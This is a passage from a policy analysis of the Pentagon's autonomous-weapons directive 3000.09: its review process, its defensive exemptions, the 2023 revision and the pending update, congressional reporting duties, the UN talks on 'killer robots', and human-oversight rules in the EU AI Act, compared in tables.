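Officials first have to establish whether the directive applies. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes cyber capabilities because, Horowitz told DefenseScoop, the Pentagon thought its other policies on them were enough. The directive would therefore not apply if the military let an AI agent attack computer networks without approval for each step. It also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, unless the Pentagon counts it as part of a weapon system.

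If an operator always chooses the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The review is required if the weapon has any mode in which it is meant to select and engage targets by itself, even if crews are supposed to leave that mode off. The Pentagon therefore can't avoid the review by promising to use an override mode only after an adversary has used one.

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

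Before development, the three officials review the weapon's design and plans. The design must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" and account for the risks to people and things that are not targets. The more harm a mistake could do, the stricter the testing plans must be. Before the weapon enters service, the officials review what the developers have demonstrated. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in an unintended way, and somebody must monitor it for changes in its surroundings or use.

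The Department of Defense requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what officials approved. Patriot's automatic mode went through such a change when the Army took its logic from a system built to fight at the edge of space. But even today, Patriot would probably not need a new review, because defence against missile attack is exempt.

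The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials involved. The directive does not define urgency. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, although another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

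The Pentagon discloses little about which weapons have been reviewed, so it is hard to tell how strict the reviews are. The nearest evidence is a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It covered officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions.

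Ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The guidelines are only a memorandum. But for a weapon that needs senior review, monitoring is a condition of entering service, so an official who doesn't know whether the weapon will be monitored is not ready for the second approval.

### The exemption for urgent defence

The most important exemption covers weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" under an operator's supervision. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx have automatic modes for such attacks. The Pentagon widened the exemption in 2023.

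| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any, except that the system may not select people as targets | Materiel, meaning military equipment and supplies |
| Defence of bases with people | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon stands somewhere else |
| Defence of crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt if the weapon is on board or linked by a network |
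| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt while they are deployed on operations |
| Does the attack have to be time-critical or a saturation attack? | Yes | Yes for bases and crewed platforms, no for uncrewed ones |

The new wording on targets protects people less than it may seem to, because military equipment includes aircraft, ships and tanks, which usually have people inside. The Tornado and the F/A-18 were materiel in this sense. The 2012 wording would probably not have excluded them either, since the system would be selecting the aircraft as its target, not the pilot. Under both versions, a gun that automatically fired at soldiers attacking a base would need the senior review, but neither version prohibits it if the officials approve.

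The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the larger change, because it doesn't require the attack to be urgent. A supervised gun guarding a robot boat could therefore be exempt from the senior review even if its operator had several minutes to approve each shot. The expected-loss rule suggests the opposite treatment, because automatic fire is harder to justify when the vessel it protects is empty. If hitting a fishing boat with its crew is 100 times as bad as losing an empty vessel, the share of tracks that must be hostile to justify automatic operation in the earlier example rises from about 3% to 77%.

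There is still a case for the exemption. An uncrewed vessel may carry weapons that the navy needs to protect its sailors, and an enemy who can destroy or capture such vessels cheaply will do so. This would justify defending them automatically against a sudden attack, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon dropped the condition of urgency.

All these defensive exemptions require an operator who can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is difficult when an attack leaves no time to approve a shot, because there may be no time to veto it either. The requirement makes more sense for a series of shots. A Phalanx operator may be unable to prevent the first burst at the wrong target but can prevent the fifth. Whether this is enough depends on what the first burst hits, and the directive doesn't specify how much damage is acceptable.

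An exempt weapon does not need the agreement of three senior officials from different parts of the Pentagon. It must still go through testing and a legal review and allow appropriate human judgement, and the Pentagon must document why it thinks the exemption applies.

Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023). His description is fair for the document's structure. But navies are buying many more uncrewed vessels, so an exemption that looked minor in 2023 may eventually cover many weapons.

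### Who decides on the day

Most of the directive is about designing, testing and supplying weapons, but it also imposes a few duties on the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. They must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval, and the training of its operators. They must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exemption without senior approval. For example, a commander would need that approval to hunt tanks with an automatic gun that the Pentagon had exempted for base defence.

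Within those limits, the directive doesn't specify which officer may put a battery into automatic mode, require a second person to agree, or set a time after which the mode must end. It leaves those decisions to the *rules of engagement*, the orders that state when forces may fire, and to commanders on the spot. The details are usually secret. After the F/A-18's loss in 2003, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' freedom to fire by issuing an order, without changing the weapon. It could relax or tighten such an order within minutes.

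American air-defence commanders also use three standing orders to control their crews. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A computer in automatic mode follows its settings, not these orders, so the system may still fire after a commander orders "hold" if nobody changes the settings or puts the launchers on standby.

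The directive requires controls to indicate clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, a rule that bears directly on the moment of switching. A display that met this requirement should have warned the tactical director in the F/A-18 case what his order would do, but Patriot's designers had finished its controls decades before the rule existed.

Hegseth's memorandum speeds up only the supply of anti-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a ten-day target for legal reviews and provisional approvals for equipment that tests suggest is low-risk. If the rules on use are old or vague, a crew may receive equipment with an automatic mode before anyone has decided who may turn that mode on.

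### The revision that has not appeared

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not published a new text by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April.

The Pentagon is creating a headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. An internal memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its head. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned weapons quickly. According to Vincent, the one-page memorandum gives dates for career fields, legislation and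 the nomination, but none for the directive.

Proposals for the revision concentrate on the definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them instead of starting again. CSIS proposes that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Officials would then review the software that proposes a target as well as the drone that hits it. But such software changes every few weeks, and three senior officials cannot review every update.

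Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about the haste. In a letter to Hegseth, which DefenseScoop obtained (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*), he asked more than half a dozen questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked what the department was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm while weapons were still in development and testing. He also asked how the new text would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations, which the present directive largely leaves out.

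Gallego also argued that if an American weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the host country might withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. An enemy who knew this could try to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had tested too little. The enemy would gain more from the political damage than from the loss of one aircraft.

### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report its actions. The fiscal 2024 defence authorisation act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members should learn of a revision even if the public does not. The fiscal 2025 act added a requirement for regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives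 the directive's review.

These duties make it harder to suspend the review quietly. But they do not give Congress a veto, and they do not apply when a crew turns on a mode the Pentagon has already approved.

The fiscal 2027 bill still appeared unsettled in early December, so it did not yet bind the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the bill for the new command as doubtful. A full combatant command needs authorisation by law, but according to the memorandum of 30 November, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

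### The UN talks

The US directive binds only American forces. Countries have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one country can block a new rule.

In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that American and Russian opposition on the final day had put the agreement in doubt. The two delegations spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington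 Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

The negotiators removed a provision that would have required people, under international rules, to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Without exceptions, the provision could have ruled out the automatic modes of existing missile defences, since no one can review each target in a saturation attack. That is a reason for an exemption like the American one, which the negotiators could have written, but it does not justify removing the provision for planned strikes as well.

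The delegations also removed the requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, and the references to explaining and tracing a system's decisions. The text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, and it restricts weapons that cannot be used within the rules of armed conflict. But it does not specify when a person must exercise that judgement, so a government could argue that a commander did so by turning the weapon on.

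The experts had already agreed in their 2023 report that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers. "When necessary" lets each government decide whether it needs these limits. IANS does not list them among the September deletions, so they may have been kept. The 2023 report does not make a comparable recommendation that somebody supervise a weapon after activation or be able to deactivate it.

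The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding.

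Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", because governments previously had a mandate only to discuss the elements of such an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the committee had asked for binding rules within a year. The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its ban would apply to a drone that searches for soldiers, but not to a Phalanx gun firing at a missile.

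In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, so three opponents cannot block a resolution, but a resolution doesn't bind them. The supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use, but it would not oblige the main producers to require human approval at any stage.

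### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law on civilian AI. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help run critical infrastructure.

Under the article, the person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and notice when it malfunctions. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. They must be free to disregard the output and able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The amount of oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

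Article 14 does not normally require approval before each action. A system under supervised autonomy can comply if the person watching it can understand and interrupt it in time. The exception is software that remotely identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, where nobody may act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

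This two-person rule is stricter than anything in the US directive about the use of a weapon. It is also easier to follow, because a police officer can usually wait for a colleague to compare two pictures. The rule will help most if the second person examines the evidence without knowing the first person's answer.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Article 14 does not yet bind the companies that make these systems.

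The Act also will not cover most of the switches described here. It excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If someone uses a military system for ordinary policing, the Act can apply to that use. A general coding agent is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 14 will not stop its user from turning off permission prompts. The article could apply if a company used the same agent to rank job applicants.

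### Which limits the rules require

Like the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot, a rule limiting who may switch a system to autonomous operation gives up speed for a better view of friendly aircraft. Requiring a second person to approve the switch helps most if that person has different information. In the Tornado case, a colleague beside the Patriot officer would have seen the same symbol, while someone at headquarters might have known where the aircraft was going.

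An expiry time is less burdensome and may prevent more mistakes. Patriot faced nine threatening missiles during 30 days in 2003. If a battery had stayed in automatic mode throughout, friendly aircraft would have been exposed to it for 720 hours. If the mode had expired after 30 minutes and crews had turned it on once for each missile, the exposure would have been 4.5 hours, less than 1% as long. This assumes that crews had enough warning to turn the mode on and would not have renewed it every half hour out of habit, the way users approve permission prompts.

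A system can return to human approval automatically in response to evidence, as well as after a set time. Claude Code's auto mode does this when actions are repeatedly blocked. A weapon could stop and wait for approval if an aircraft it was engaging answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Recording each switch would not prevent an error as it happened, but investigators could have used such a record to settle which mode the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was in.

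The table compares what the US directive, the EU's AI Act and the UN experts' 2023 report require. The UN report is not binding, and the EU rules do not apply yet.

| Limit on a switch | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | UN experts' 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising rank | Three senior officials approve non-exempt weapons; open for the switch itself | No rank; the overseer needs competence, training and authority | Open |
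| Second person | Open for the switch itself | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions; otherwise open | Open |
| Target class | Materiel only for the exempt defensive systems; otherwise a matter for the review | No equivalent; users must follow the provider's instructions | Recommended when necessary |
| Area | Required, but the commander's intentions determine the size | Open | Recommended when necessary |
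| Expiry | Each engagement must end within the intended time; open for how long the mode stays on | Open | Recommended for the operation when necessary |
| Automatic return to human approval | A weapon that cannot keep within its limits must stop or ask the operator; the mode itself may stay on | Open; a person must be able to stop the system | Open |
| Logging | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology; no explicit duty to record each switch | Automatic event logs, which users keep for at least six months | Open |
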